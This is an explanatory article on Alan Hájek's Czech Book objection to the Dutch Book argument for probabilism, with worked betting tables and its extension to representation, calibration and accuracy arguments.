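# The Czech Book argument: Alan Hájek's mirror image of the Dutch Book argument

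## Dutch Book arguments before 2005

In 2005, the philosopher Alan Hájek raised the Czech Book argument as an objection to the best-known defence of the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. That defence, the Dutch Book argument, starts from the fact that anyone whose degrees of belief break those laws will regard each bet in some set as fair, even though the bets together guarantee a loss. Hájek pointed out that the same person will also regard as fair each bet in a set that guarantees a gain (a Czech Book). If the sure loss is a reason to obey the laws, the sure gain seems to be an equally good reason to break them.

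### Credences and fair prices

Beliefs come in degrees. You may be fairly confident that it will rain tomorrow and more confident that two and two make four. Philosophers represent these degrees by numbers called credences. Probabilism is the view that rational credences must obey the axioms of probability. To argue for probabilism, one must first connect these numbers with what people do.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, looked for that connection in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Donald Gillies recounts his reasoning in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey thought an instrument might one day measure belief directly. He rejected the idea that the strength of a belief is the strength of a feeling, since people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. He settled on the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief, and betting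 was the easiest action to measure.

In these arguments, a bet on a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Your fair price for the bet is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell it. If your fair price for a bet on heads is 50 cents, your credence in heads is 0.5.

The willingness to take either side matters. Gillies compares it to asking a share dealer what BP shares are worth. A dealer who knows you want to sell will name a low figure, and one who knows you want to buy will name a high one, but a dealer who doesn't know which you want has to give an honest valuation. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made a similar point in 1931, in a passage translated in Maggis's *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* (2023). He thought that love or fear of risk may affect the price someone sets for a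 single bet, but not the price set by someone who has to act as a bookmaker and accept any bet, in either direction, on the same terms.

Ramsey and de Finetti worked independently. Ramsey read a large part of his paper to a Cambridge philosophy club, but he died in 1930 and the paper came out in 1931. De Finetti said he had a complete exposition of his theory by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. According to Gillies, Ramsey died without knowing of de Finetti's work, and de Finetti probably read Ramsey's paper only after 1937, when his own views were complete.

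### The Dutch Book theorem

There are three axioms of probability that matter here.

- Non-negativity: no credence is below 0.
- Normalization: your credence in a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", is 1.
- Finite additivity: if two propositions cannot both be true, your credence that one or the other is true is the sum of your credences in each.

Credences that obey the axioms are coherent, and credences that violate any of them are incoherent. (De Finetti used "incoherent" for credences open to a sure loss. The theorems below make the two usages pick out the same people.)

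A Dutch Book is a set of bets, each of which you consider fair, that together guarantee you a loss. According to the Dutch Book theorem, if your credences are incoherent, there is a Dutch Book against you. For example, suppose A and B are propositions that cannot both be true, such as that one horse wins a race outright and that another horse wins it outright. If your fair prices are 30 cents for a bet on A, 40 cents for a bet on B and 80 cents for a bet on "A or B", you are incoherent, because additivity requires the last price to be 70 cents.

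Suppose that you buy the bet on "A or B" for 80 cents, and sell the bets on A and on B for 30 and 40 cents. You consider each transaction fair. The table gives your net result from each, in cents.

| Case | "A or B", bought for 80 | A, sold for 30 | B, sold for 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +20 | −70 | +40 | −10 |
| B is true | +20 | +30 | −60 | −10 |
| Neither is true | −80 | +30 | +40 | −10 |

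You lose 10 cents whatever happens. You pay 80 cents for the bet you buy and take in 70 cents for the two you sell, so you start 10 cents down. If one of the horses wins, you collect a dollar on the bet you bought and owe a dollar on one of the bets you sold, and if neither wins, nobody owes anything. The same method works for any prices at which "A or B" costs more than A and B together, and the loss is always the difference. If "A or B" costs less than the two together, say 60 cents, you sell that bet and buy the other two, and again lose 10 cents.

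The arguments for the other axioms are shorter. If your fair price for a bet is negative, you are willing to pay someone to take it from you, and since you can't get anything back from the bet, you lose at least what you paid. If your fair price for a bet on a tautology is 90 cents, you are willing to sell the bet for 90 cents even though it is certain to cost you a dollar. If your fair price is $1.10, you are willing to buy the bet for $1.10 even though it is certain to pay only a dollar.

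In a Dutch Book, your loss follows from your prices alone, and you could in principle discover it just by reasoning. The bookmaker doesn't have to be cunning or know anything about the race. Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*, a survey of the subject, that a bumbling or even a kindly bookmaker might sell you the same bets by accident. By contrast, a bookmaker who has fixed the race so that A comes true can take money from anybody, coherent or not, but would have lost those bets had A been false.

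The name "Dutch Book" is bookmakers' slang. Ramsey wrote only of "a book being made against you". Sherman Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), reported that professional bookmakers called a book that loses no matter what a "dutch book". Some trace the phrase to the canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century, but Hájek considers this rather speculative. Dutch Books are closely related to what economists have long called arbitrage, making a riskless profit from inconsistent prices.

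### The converse theorem

The Dutch Book theorem does not by itself give you any reason to be coherent, because it does not rule out Dutch Books against people who obey the axioms. Hájek calls this a "gaping loophole" and compares it to arguing that you should keep a rule because you will eventually die if you break it. Everyone who keeps the rule will die too, so that is no reason to keep it.

What closes the loophole is the Converse Dutch Book theorem. If your credences obey the probability axioms, there is no Dutch Book against you.

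The proof is short. It uses the notion of expected value, which is the average of the possible results of a bet, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that you are coherent and that your credence in some proposition is p. You buy a bet on it at your fair price, p dollars. With probability p you gain 1 − p, and with probability 1 − p you lose p, so the expected value of the bet is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

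Selling the bet reverses the signs, so the expected value is still zero. For a coherent agent, the expected value of any finite set of such bets is the sum of the expected values of its members, which is also zero. If the set lost money in every possible case, its expected value would be an average of losses and therefore negative. So the set cannot lose in every case.

In the horse example, suppose you lower your price for "A or B" to 70 cents. Your credences are now coherent: 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.3 in neither. The three transactions from the table then add up to zero in every case. You can still lose money on other sets of bets. If you buy the bets on A and on B, you gain 30 cents if either horse wins and lose 70 cents if neither does, but by your credences your expected gain is zero (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 = 0).

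With the old price of 80 cents, the proof fails at the step that adds the expected values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that each bet still has an expected value of zero when calculated from your credence in that one proposition. Yet together the three bets lose you 10 cents in every case. No single assignment of probabilities to the three cases yields all three of your prices, so the bets' expected values are not based on the same probabilities and can't be added.

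A geometric picture that goes back to de Finetti gives both theorems. This version follows *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2013 post on the blog M-Phi. Your credences in A, B and "A or B" can be written as a point in space, say (0.3, 0.4, 0.8). The three possible cases are also points, with 1 for true and 0 for false. They are (1, 0, 1) if A is true, (0, 1, 1) if B is true, and (0, 0, 0) if neither is. The coherent credences are exactly the points of the triangle with these corners. Your point lies slightly off the triangle, and the shortest line from the triangle to it runs in the direction (−1, −1, 1). This direction describes a Dutch Book in which you sell one bet on A, sell one on B, and buy one on "A or B". If your credences lie on the triangle, no combination of bets at those prices loses in all three cases.

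Credit for the converse usually goes to Lehman and John Kemeny, who proved it independently and published in the same year. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) addressed a gap in the theory of "degree of confirmation", the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, which Rudolf Carnap and others were developing. They had adopted the axioms that hold for frequencies, but in Kemeny's view had not justified doing so. Kemeny showed that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for degrees of confirmation to serve as fair betting rates.

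De Finetti may deserve more of the credit. Lehman described the first theorem in his paper as essentially contained in de Finetti's work, and Maggis credits both directions of the Dutch Book theorem to de Finetti's 1931 writings. Ramsey stated the converse in 1926 but left no record of a proof.

The converse must be worded carefully. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finite sets of bets, and it also matters which truths normalization covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if it covers only the tautologies of propositional logic, you can obey all three axioms and still be less than certain that if some particular thing is red, then something is red. That is a logical truth but not a propositional tautology, and betting against it guarantees a loss. One remedy is to extend the axiom to all logical truths, or to all necessary ones. Another is to tighten the definition of a sure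 loss.

### The argument for probabilism

With both theorems in hand, the standard argument runs as follows. The list adapts Hájek's own, with the converse added, as he recommends.

1. Your credences match your fair prices.
2. If your fair prices violate the probability axioms, there is a Dutch Book against you (the Dutch Book theorem).
3. If your fair prices obey the probability axioms, there is no Dutch Book against you (the Converse Dutch Book theorem).
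4. If there is a Dutch Book against you, you are open to losing money however the world turns out.
5. If you are avoidably open to such a loss, you are irrational.

Therefore, if your credences violate the probability axioms, you are irrational.

Premise 5 includes the word "avoidably" because of the loophole. Without premise 3, nothing would guarantee that anyone could avoid the loss.

Premises 2 and 3 are mathematics, and critics before 2005 mostly attacked the others. They objected that credences need not match betting prices, because prices also depend on things other than belief. For example, someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble for it at terrible odds. Ramsey had tried to avoid such cases by measuring the stakes in utility, or how much a person values the outcome, while the early de Finetti used money. Gillies also prefers money, in sums small enough not to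 hurt and large enough to make the bettor think.

A blunter objection to premise 4 was that an incoherent person can refuse to bet. In 1976 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter answered with a situation in which you cannot refuse. You must post your prices, and an opponent then sets the stakes and chooses which side of each bet you take. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara replied in 1979 that even this opponent might fail to exploit you, for instance if constructing the book required knowing a very complicated logical truth. The premise also relies on the package principle, which assumes that the value of a set of bets is the sum of the values of the individual bets. Some philosophers concluded that a Dutch Book matters as a sign of inconsistency in the beliefs themselves, not because of the money lost.

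There was much less discussion of which bets should count. Ramsey's remark about a book being made against you concerned the "odds acceptable on different propositions". If 80 cents is your fair price for a bet on "A or B", then buying it for 80 cents is acceptable to you, but surely so is buying it for 75. Most later authors nevertheless considered only bets at exactly the fair price. In the scheme that Gillies takes from de Finetti, you name a betting rate and your opponent chooses the size and direction of the bet at that rate. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* likewise prices every bet at exactly your credence times the stake. Hájek's objection depends on this restriction, even though the Dutch Book against the 80-cent price needs only bets at the fair price. He repairs the argument by going back to Ramsey's wording.

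## 2005: the argument from sure gains, and Hájek's repair

Hájek's *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005) opens by comparing the Dutch Book argument to Route 66, since both were about to turn 80 and had had mixed fortunes. Supporters of the argument included de Finetti, Carnap, Kemeny, Lehman and Richard Jeffrey, but opinion was sharply divided. Hájek's new objection concerns sets of bets that the argument leaves out. It does not depend on any gap between credences and prices, or on any doubt about the package principle.

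In 2005 Hájek called this the "Good Book" argument. He renamed it the "Czech Book" argument in *Arguments For—Or Against—Probabilism?* (2008), as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had suggested.

### The Czech Book theorem

A Czech Book is a set of bets that you consider individually fair but that together guarantee you a gain. According to the Czech Book theorem, if your credences are incoherent, there is a Czech Book for you.

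The proof swaps buyer and seller in every bet of the Dutch Book that the Dutch Book theorem provides. You would equally buy or sell a bet at your fair price, so you consider each reversed bet fair too. Reversing a bet turns its losses into equal gains and its gains into equal losses. Since the original set loses money in every case, the reversed set makes money in every case.

In the horse example, your fair prices were 30 cents for a bet on A, 40 cents for a bet on B and 80 cents for a bet on "A or B". This time you sell the bet on "A or B" and buy the other two. The results are in cents.

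| Case | "A or B", sold for 80 | A, bought for 30 | B, bought for 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −20 | +70 | −40 | +10 |
| B is true | −20 | −30 | +60 | +10 |
| Neither is true | +80 | −30 | −40 | +10 |

You take in 80 cents and pay out 70, and if you owe anything on the bet you sold, you collect the same amount on one of the bets you bought.

The same swap works for the other axioms. If your fair price for a bet is minus 5 cents, you consider it fair for someone to pay you 5 cents to take the bet, and since the bet can't cost you anything, you gain at least 5 cents. If your fair price for a bet on a tautology is 90 cents, you can buy a guaranteed dollar for 90 cents, and if it is $1.10, you can sell one for $1.10.

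The general proof takes one line of algebra. Let cᵢ be your fair price for the i-th bet, and let vᵢ be 1 if that bet wins and 0 if it loses. Let sᵢ be the number of these bets you buy, with a negative number if you sell. Your net result is

s₁(v₁ − c₁) + s₂(v₂ − c₂) + … + sₙ(vₙ − cₙ).

A Dutch Book is a choice of the numbers sᵢ that makes this sum negative in every possible case. Changing the sign of every sᵢ changes the sign of the sum, so it becomes positive in every case. The two books are the same size, and if you took both, all the transactions would cancel.

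The Czech Book theorem also has a converse. If your credences are coherent, there is no Czech Book for you. If there were one, you could reverse all its bets to get a Dutch Book against you, which the Converse Dutch Book theorem rules out for coherent credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the converse for losses and wins together, since a sure loss for one side of the bets is a sure win for the other.

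Together, the four theorems amount to two statements:

- There is a Dutch Book against you if and only if your credences are incoherent.
- There is a Czech Book for you if and only if your credences are incoherent.

The Czech Book theorem is the Dutch Book theorem with the incoherent person's loss replaced by a gain. Hájek calls it a mirror-image theorem because it has the same form as the Dutch Book theorem but seems to support the opposite conclusion. It is easy to confuse with the Converse Dutch Book theorem, which is that coherent people do not face the loss.

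### The parody

With the new theorems, one can write out an argument that follows the Dutch Book argument step by step.

1. Your credences match your fair prices.
2. If your fair prices violate the probability axioms, there is a Czech Book for you (the Czech Book theorem).
3. If your fair prices obey the probability axioms, there is no Czech Book for you (the converse Czech Book theorem).
4. If there is no Czech Book for you, you are closed off from gaining money however the world turns out.
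5. If you are avoidably closed off from such a gain, you are irrational.

Therefore, if your credences obey the probability axioms, you are irrational.

Premises 2 and 3 swap roles. In the Dutch Book argument, premise 2 shows that incoherent people face the loss, and premise 3 that they could have avoided it. Here, premise 3 shows that coherent people miss the gain, and premise 2 that they could have had it.

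Hájek describes the two arguments as having "exactly equal strength". If both were good, it would be impossible to be rational, because coherent people would be irrational for missing a sure gain and everyone else for being open to a sure loss. Hájek looks for some further consideration that would favour probabilism, and does not recommend incoherence.

The parody shows that the inference from the Dutch Book theorem to probabilism fails. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem itself, since the Czech Book theorem is true only because the Dutch Book theorem is. If you are incoherent, some set of bets that you consider fair would lose you money for certain. It doesn't follow that you are irrational, because an inference of the same form from the Czech Book theorem, which is also true, would show that coherent people are irrational.

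You can make the Dutch Book argument formally valid by adding a premise about rationality, such as premise 5 in the version given earlier, but the problem then lies in that premise. It implies that an avoidable sure loss makes you irrational whatever else comes with it. But you can rule out the loss only by becoming coherent, which also rules out the sure gain of a Czech Book. Defending the premise therefore requires some reason to think that the loss matters more than the gain.

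To answer the parody, a defender of the Dutch Book argument has to find some difference between the two books. Replying that sure losses are especially bad isn't enough, because, as Hájek points out in his survey, losing a penny for certain is better than accepting a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Attacking the premises that the two arguments share doesn't help either. The three bets in the table may not be worth the sum of their separate values, and a person's prices may not reveal her credences, but if these objections defeat the parody, they defeat the Dutch Book argument too.

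### The bad neighbourhood defence

One difference is that you are likely to meet many people who would like to take your money and few who would like to give you theirs. If exploiters outnumber benefactors where you live, incoherence will probably cost you more than it earns you.

This is clearly right in some settings. Hájek's survey describes a game based on de Finetti's ideas, with two players called the Agent and the Dutchman. The Agent first assigns a number to each of finitely many possible states. The Dutchman sees the numbers, then sets the stake of a bet on each state and decides whether the Agent buys or sells it. Whatever one player wins, the other loses. The Dutchman can always set every stake to zero, so he never has to lose. He can make the Agent lose for certain only if her numbers are incoherent. An incoherent Agent has Czech Books in this game too, but the Dutchman has no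 reason to choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly notes that in any contest where both sides are trying to maximise their gains, an incoherent person could make a sure gain only if the other side made a mistake.

But most of life isn't like this game, and Hájek rejects the defence. The theorems concern abstract sets of bets. If you are incoherent, there is a set that guarantees you a loss and another that guarantees you a gain. No theorem about probability can settle whether anybody will ever offer you either one.

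A sure gain doesn't depend on anyone's generosity either, because the bets can be spread over several bookies. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.85 in "A or B" and so is happy to buy that bet from you for 80 cents. A second has a credence of 0.25 in A and is happy to sell you the bet on A for 30 cents. A third has a credence of 0.35 in B and is happy to sell you the bet on B for 40 cents. All three may be coherent. Each thinks they have got the better of you, and none has to know about the others, yet you gain 10 cents whatever happens. This doesn't show that sure gains are as common as sure losses.

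Hájek's most general reply is that the case for coherence should not depend on your opinions about your neighbours. Those opinions concern contingent matters, and probabilism should not dictate them. Most people rightly believe that their neighbourhoods are free of Dutch Bookies, and it would be odd if rationality required them to be paranoid. Hájek compares the bare possibility of meeting such a bookie to that of dying painfully in Venice. You can die in Venice only if you go there, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. A sensible decision depends on how likely such a death is and how much you want to see the city.

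The defence can also support incoherence. If the risk of meeting bettors who would exploit incoherent odds is a reason to be coherent, then the prospect of meeting bettors who would lose to such odds is a reason not to be. Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence* (1987), imagined a bookie who knows that his only bettor will always respond to incoherent odds by taking the losing side. This bookie would do well to post incoherent odds, since he would be sure to gain. Skyrms called the case extreme and absurd, and mentioned it only in passing, to illustrate how much the best odds to post depend on who is going to bet.

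Skyrms concluded that one shouldn't use the "spectre of the cunning bettor" to frighten people into obeying the laws of probability. He thought, as he believed Ramsey had, that the bettor is only a dramatic device. The real fault of the person in the horse example is that she puts two prices on the same thing. A bet on "A or B" pays what the separate bets on A and B pay together, but she values it at 80 cents under one description and 70 cents under the other. This diagnosis doesn't rely on the neighbours, and it doesn't single out losses, because the Czech Book reveals the same two prices.

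### Fair-or-favourable bets

The theorems so far cover only bets at exactly your fair price. They leave out bets you consider favourable, such as buying a bet you value at 80 cents for 75, or selling it for 85. Hájek's repair is to replace "fair" with "fair-or-favourable" in all four theorems. He then checks which of them are still true.

| Theorem | Using only fair bets | Using fair-or-favourable bets |
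|---|---|---|
| Dutch Book theorem: if you are incoherent, some set of bets guarantees you a loss | True | True |
| Converse Dutch Book theorem: if you are coherent, no set of bets guarantees you a loss | True | True |
| Czech Book theorem: if you are incoherent, some set of bets guarantees you a gain | True | True |
| Converse Czech Book theorem: if you are coherent, no set of bets guarantees you a gain | True | **False** |

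Every fair bet is also fair-or-favourable, so the old sets of bets still qualify and the two theorems about incoherent people still hold. The converses are more vulnerable. Each is a claim that no set of a certain kind exists, and with more bets to choose from, there are more ways to build one.

The Converse Dutch Book theorem nevertheless holds. Suppose that you are coherent and that your credence in some proposition is p. You buy a bet on it for q dollars, where q is no more than p. The expected value of the bet is

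p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q,

which is zero or more. If you sell the bet instead, for a price q that is no less than p, the expected value is q − p, which is again zero or more. The rest of the earlier proof carries over. The expected values in a finite set still add up, so the total can't be negative, as it would be if the set lost money in every case.

The restriction to finite sets is important. In his survey, Hájek retells a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which she wants above all to avoid. Whichever piece she considers, she is better off taking it, but if she takes them all, she has to leave. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe a similar problem with infinite sets of bets, and conclude that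 you can rationally consider every bet in an infinite package favourable and the package as a whole unfavourable.

A single bet is a counterexample to the converse Czech Book theorem. If you are coherent, your fair price for a bet on a tautology is $1. If someone offers you that bet for 80 cents, you gladly accept and gain 20 cents whatever happens.

A coherent person can also make the three trades that gave the incoherent person her sure gain. Suppose your fair prices are 30 cents for a bet on A, 40 cents for a bet on B and 70 cents for a bet on "A or B", which is coherent. You would consider it fair to buy the first two bets at those prices and favourable to sell the third for 80 cents. You would then gain 10 cents in every case, just as she did. Unlike her, you would not make the same trades in the opposite direction, because you would be paying 80 cents for a bet that you value at 70.

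So premise 3 of the parody is false once favourable bets count, because coherent people are open to sure gains too. The parody has the same loophole that Hájek found in the Dutch Book argument when it lacked a converse. Nobody has a reason to become incoherent to be open to sure gains if everyone already is. Hájek allows that such an argument can sometimes work with a weaker converse, on which people who obey a rule might escape the consequence, even if some of them don't. For the parody, at least some coherent people would have to be closed off from sure gains, but all of them would pay 80 cents for a bet that is certain to return a dollar.

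Both theorems of the Dutch Book argument still hold. Incoherent people are open to a sure loss from bets they find acceptable, and coherent people are not.

### Why count favourable bets?

All four theorems remain true of bets at exactly the fair price, so the original symmetry still holds for those bets, and someone who thinks that only they matter can still run the parody. Hájek therefore needs a reason to count bets on better than fair terms, and his reason is that people accept them. It would be strange to pay 80 cents for a bet and refuse it at 75, even if people don't accept every fair-or-favourable bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia objects.

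Favourable bets arguably have a better claim to be included than fair ones. At exactly your fair price, you are indifferent between betting and not betting, so you have no reason to accept the bets in a Dutch Book, whereas at a better price you do. Favourable bets alone can also produce a sure loss. Suppose each trade at the earlier incoherent prices of 30, 40 and 80 cents is improved by a cent in your favour. You buy the bet on "A or B" for 79 cents, and you sell the bets on A and B for 31 and 41 cents. You consider each trade a small bargain, but you still lose 7 cents in every case. The same can be done with any Dutch Book, provided that the improvements add up to less than the sure loss.

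Widening the class further to include unfavourable bets would be a mistake. A coherent person could then buy a certain dollar for $1.20, so the Converse Dutch Book theorem would fail along with the converse Czech Book theorem, and coherence would no longer protect anyone from sure losses. Hájek's class excludes bets that are worse than fair by your own lights, which you have no reason to take.

The wider wording had been used before. Ramsey had written of acceptable odds, and Skyrms used "fair or favourable" bets in 1980. In *Coherence*, Skyrms again describes a bookie who will trade at "the fair price or better". This bookie puts a value of one ounce on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, one ounce on a similar contract on Molly, and four ounces on a contract that pays if either horse wins. A bettor can buy the two single contracts for two ounces, sell the combined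 one for four, and repeat this with the proceeds. All these trades are at exactly the bookie's own prices, so the words "or better" do not change the bettor's profit and affect only who else could be sure of a gain, a question Skyrms did not need to address.

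## 2008: the same test applied to three other arguments for probabilism

Three of the best-known arguments for probabilism that don't use sure losses rely on preferences, on frequencies and on truth. In *Arguments For—Or Against—Probabilism?*, Hájek applied the test he had used on the Dutch Book argument to all three, and found that each has its own mirror image.

### The common form

Each argument starts from a theorem and concludes that probabilism is true. Roughly, the theorem is that if your credences are incoherent, something exists that seems to show you are irrational, such as a Dutch Book against you. Hájek objects that the existence of one such thing proves little. There are infinitely many sets of bets, and infinitely many credences you could have had instead. One of these may count against incoherence while another counts just as strongly in its favour, as a Czech Book does.

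| Argument | Theorem | Mirror-image theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Book | If you are incoherent, some set of bets you consider fair guarantees you a loss | If you are incoherent, some set of bets you consider fair guarantees you a gain |
| Representation | If your preferences obey certain axioms, some coherent credences fit them | If your preferences obey the same axioms, some incoherent credences fit them |
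| Calibration | If you are incoherent, some coherent credences are closer to the frequencies in every case | If you are incoherent, some other incoherent credences are closer to the frequencies in every case |
| Accuracy | If you are incoherent, some coherent credences are closer to the truth in every case | If you are incoherent, some other incoherent credences are closer to the truth in every case |

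The Dutch Book theorem got help from fair-or-favourable bets, and each of the other three theorems needs some help of its own.

### Representation theorems

Representation theorems show that if your preferences obey certain axioms, there are coherent credences and utilities on which you always prefer the option with the higher expected utility. One such axiom is transitivity, which requires that if you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, you prefer tea to water. Supporters of the argument based on these theorems conclude that a rational person has coherent credences.

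Lyle Zynda showed in "Representation theorems and realism about degrees of belief" (2000) that the same preferences also fit incoherent credences. He multiplied each coherent credence p by nine and added one, which gives numbers b between 1 and 10. In the horse example, coherent credences of 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.7 in "A or B" become 3.7, 4.6 and 7.3. If b were additive, the last number would be 8.3, the sum of the first two.

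To recover your preferences from b, you need a different decision rule. Multiply the utility u of each possible result by its b, add these up, and then subtract the plain sum of the utilities. This gives

Σ(9p + 1)u − Σu = 9Σpu,

which is nine times the expected utility, so the new rule ranks all options as the old one did. For example, a prize worth 10 if A wins has an expected utility of 3, and a prize worth 4 if A loses has an expected utility of 2.8. Under the new rule they get 27 and 25.2.

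You might object that b only changes the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), treats the use of 0 and 1 as a convention, and states additivity as the requirement that your credences in "X or Y" and "X and Y" have the same sum as your credences in X and Y. Zynda's numbers satisfy this requirement, since the impossible proposition "A and B" gets 1, and 7.3 + 1 = 3.7 + 4.6. But squaring the original credences does more than change the scale. It gives 0.09, 0.16 and 0.49, which are not additive on either formulation, and a rule that takes square roots before calculating expected utility would still yield the same preferences.

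So the theorem shows that you can be described as having coherent credences, but not that you have them. Zynda thought a defender of the argument could give up the idea that credences are real numerical states of mind, or could appeal to other considerations, such as simplicity, to single out the coherent description. Maximising expected utility is certainly the simpler rule, but an appeal to simplicity makes the case for probabilism depend on assuming that the simplest description is the true one.

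Hájek makes the point with a joke theory in which voodoo spirits are at war inside you, and you prefer one thing to another when more of them favour it. Preferences that obey the axioms fit this theory very well, but that isn't evidence that the spirits exist.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days for which she forecasts a 20% chance of rain. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony used this idea to argue for probabilism in the 1980s. Frequencies obey the probability axioms, since the proportions of wet and dry days must add up to one. Credences of 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain therefore can't both match the frequencies, and some coherent credences are sure to be closer.

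We can construct the mirror image by raising both credences by 0.025, to 0.225 and 0.725. This reduces their total squared distance from the frequencies, whatever the weather has been, but the new credences are still incoherent.

Here Hájek could supply the missing converse: if your credences are coherent, no others are better calibrated in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives related theorems that make this plausible. For any coherent credences, some possible series of events has frequencies that match them exactly or come as close as you like. When the match is exact, no other credences can be better calibrated.

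Hájek still had doubts about the argument, and it is fair to ask why calibration is worth wanting. Suppose a coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on the rest. A credence of 0.001 that the first toss lands heads is then perfectly calibrated. A credence of 0.993 is badly calibrated but much closer to the truth.

### Accuracy

In "A nonpragmatic vindication of probabilism" (1998), James Joyce tried to defend probabilism by appealing directly to truth. A credence is more accurate the higher it is if the proposition is true, and the lower it is if the proposition is false. Joyce proved that, on any measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that accuracy-dominates it, meaning that the rival is more accurate however the world turns out.

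Squared error is one such measure. For each proposition, you square the difference between your credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Your score is the sum of these squares, and lower scores are better. If your credences are 0.2 in rain and 0.7 in no rain, you score 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13 if it rains and 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 if it doesn't. The table compares these credences with two alternatives.

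| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Coherent? | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | No | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.225 | 0.725 | No | 1.12625 | 0.12625 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 1.125 | 0.125 |

Both alternatives beat the original in both cases. You have a reason to give up 0.2 and 0.7, but dominance alone doesn't require you to become coherent, because you could also improve by moving to the second row.

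The example is typical. If a coherent set of credences dominates yours, so does every set close enough to it, provided that the measure is continuous, meaning that small changes in credence make only small changes in the score. Some of those nearby sets are incoherent. Every theorem of this kind that uses a continuous measure therefore has a mirror image.

A natural reply is that we shouldn't stop at the second row, because the third row beats it in both cases and nothing beats the third row in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) builds this reply into the argument's rule of rationality. Under this rule, a rival that dominates your credences makes them irrational only if nothing dominates the rival, even weakly (at least as good in every case and better in some).

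For squared error, one can prove that coherent credences are stable. If your credence in a proposition is p, your expected penalty for having a credence of x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is lowest when x = p. A coherent person therefore expects any other credences to score worse than her own. If a rival scored better in every case, she would have to expect it to score better, which is a contradiction. The Converse Dutch Book theorem has a similar proof.

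### Does the repair beg the question?

Other measures don't have this property. Suppose you measure inaccuracy by adding up the differences without squaring them. You know that a die is fair, so you have a credence of 1/6 in each of the six possible results. Whichever face comes up, your total error is 5/6 + 5 × 1/6 = 10/6. Someone with a credence of 0 in each result has a total error of 1. On this measure, she is more accurate than you in every case, even though she rules out each of the six results.

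Patrick Maher, criticising Joyce in 2002, had called this measure natural and noted that teachers grade in a similar way. Joyce replied that archery targets have circular rings, which correspond to squared error. He thought that the die example ruled out plain differences as a measure. He also conceded that his 1998 paper had not adequately defended the claim that coherent credences are never dominated.

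His 2009 theorem covers sets of propositions of which exactly one is true, and places three conditions on a measure of accuracy:

- If you move some credences closer to the truth and none further away, your score improves.
- Scores are finite, and small changes in credence make only small changes in the score.
- No rival set of credences is at least as accurate as a coherent set in every possible case.

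Joyce calls the third condition Coherent Admissibility. (The printed version prohibited only rivals that were also better in at least one case. Joyce later added a note deleting that clause, because the proof must also exclude ties.) From these conditions he proves that every incoherent set has a coherent rival that dominates it, and that no coherent set has any rival that dominates it.

Because of the second half of this result, dominance gives no reason to abandon coherent credences. But as Joyce says in the proof, that half just restates Coherent Admissibility. Hájek therefore charged that the argument begs the question. If defenders of probabilism can require that nothing dominates coherent credences, opponents can propose Incoherent Admissibility, which requires that nothing dominates incoherent ones. For rain and no rain, adding up the plain differences even satisfies this condition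 if dominance means being strictly better in every case. For any pair of credences, the score if it rains plus the score if it doesn't equals 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases.

Joyce considers his condition modest, since it requires only that coherent credences be permissible. That alone doesn't answer Hájek, because an opponent could say the same of Incoherent Admissibility. Joyce's argument from objective chance is a stronger reply. If all you know about a die is that each face has a chance of 1/6, your credence in each should be 1/6. More generally, for any coherent credences, you could learn that they match the chances, and they would then be the only rational credences to have. They couldn't be the only rational ones if some rival were at least as accurate in every case. An opponent can't defend incoherent credences this way if chances always obey the probability axioms.

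Hájek answered that some coherent credences could not be chances. You may have a credence of 0.6 that a coin is fair, but it isn't obvious that the coin's being fair has a chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* suggests that the same may be true of propositions about ethics, mathematics or your own location.

A footnote in Joyce's paper offers a way round this. Suppose that a measure depends only on your credences and on which propositions are true, not on what the propositions are about. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 about whether the coin is fair then get the same scores as credences of 0.6 and 0.4 about the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The draw can have those chances, so if nothing dominates the credences about the urn, nothing dominates the credences about the coin. This seems a good answer for anyone who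 thinks that accuracy has nothing to do with subject matter, but those who give more weight to informative or important truths can still resist it.

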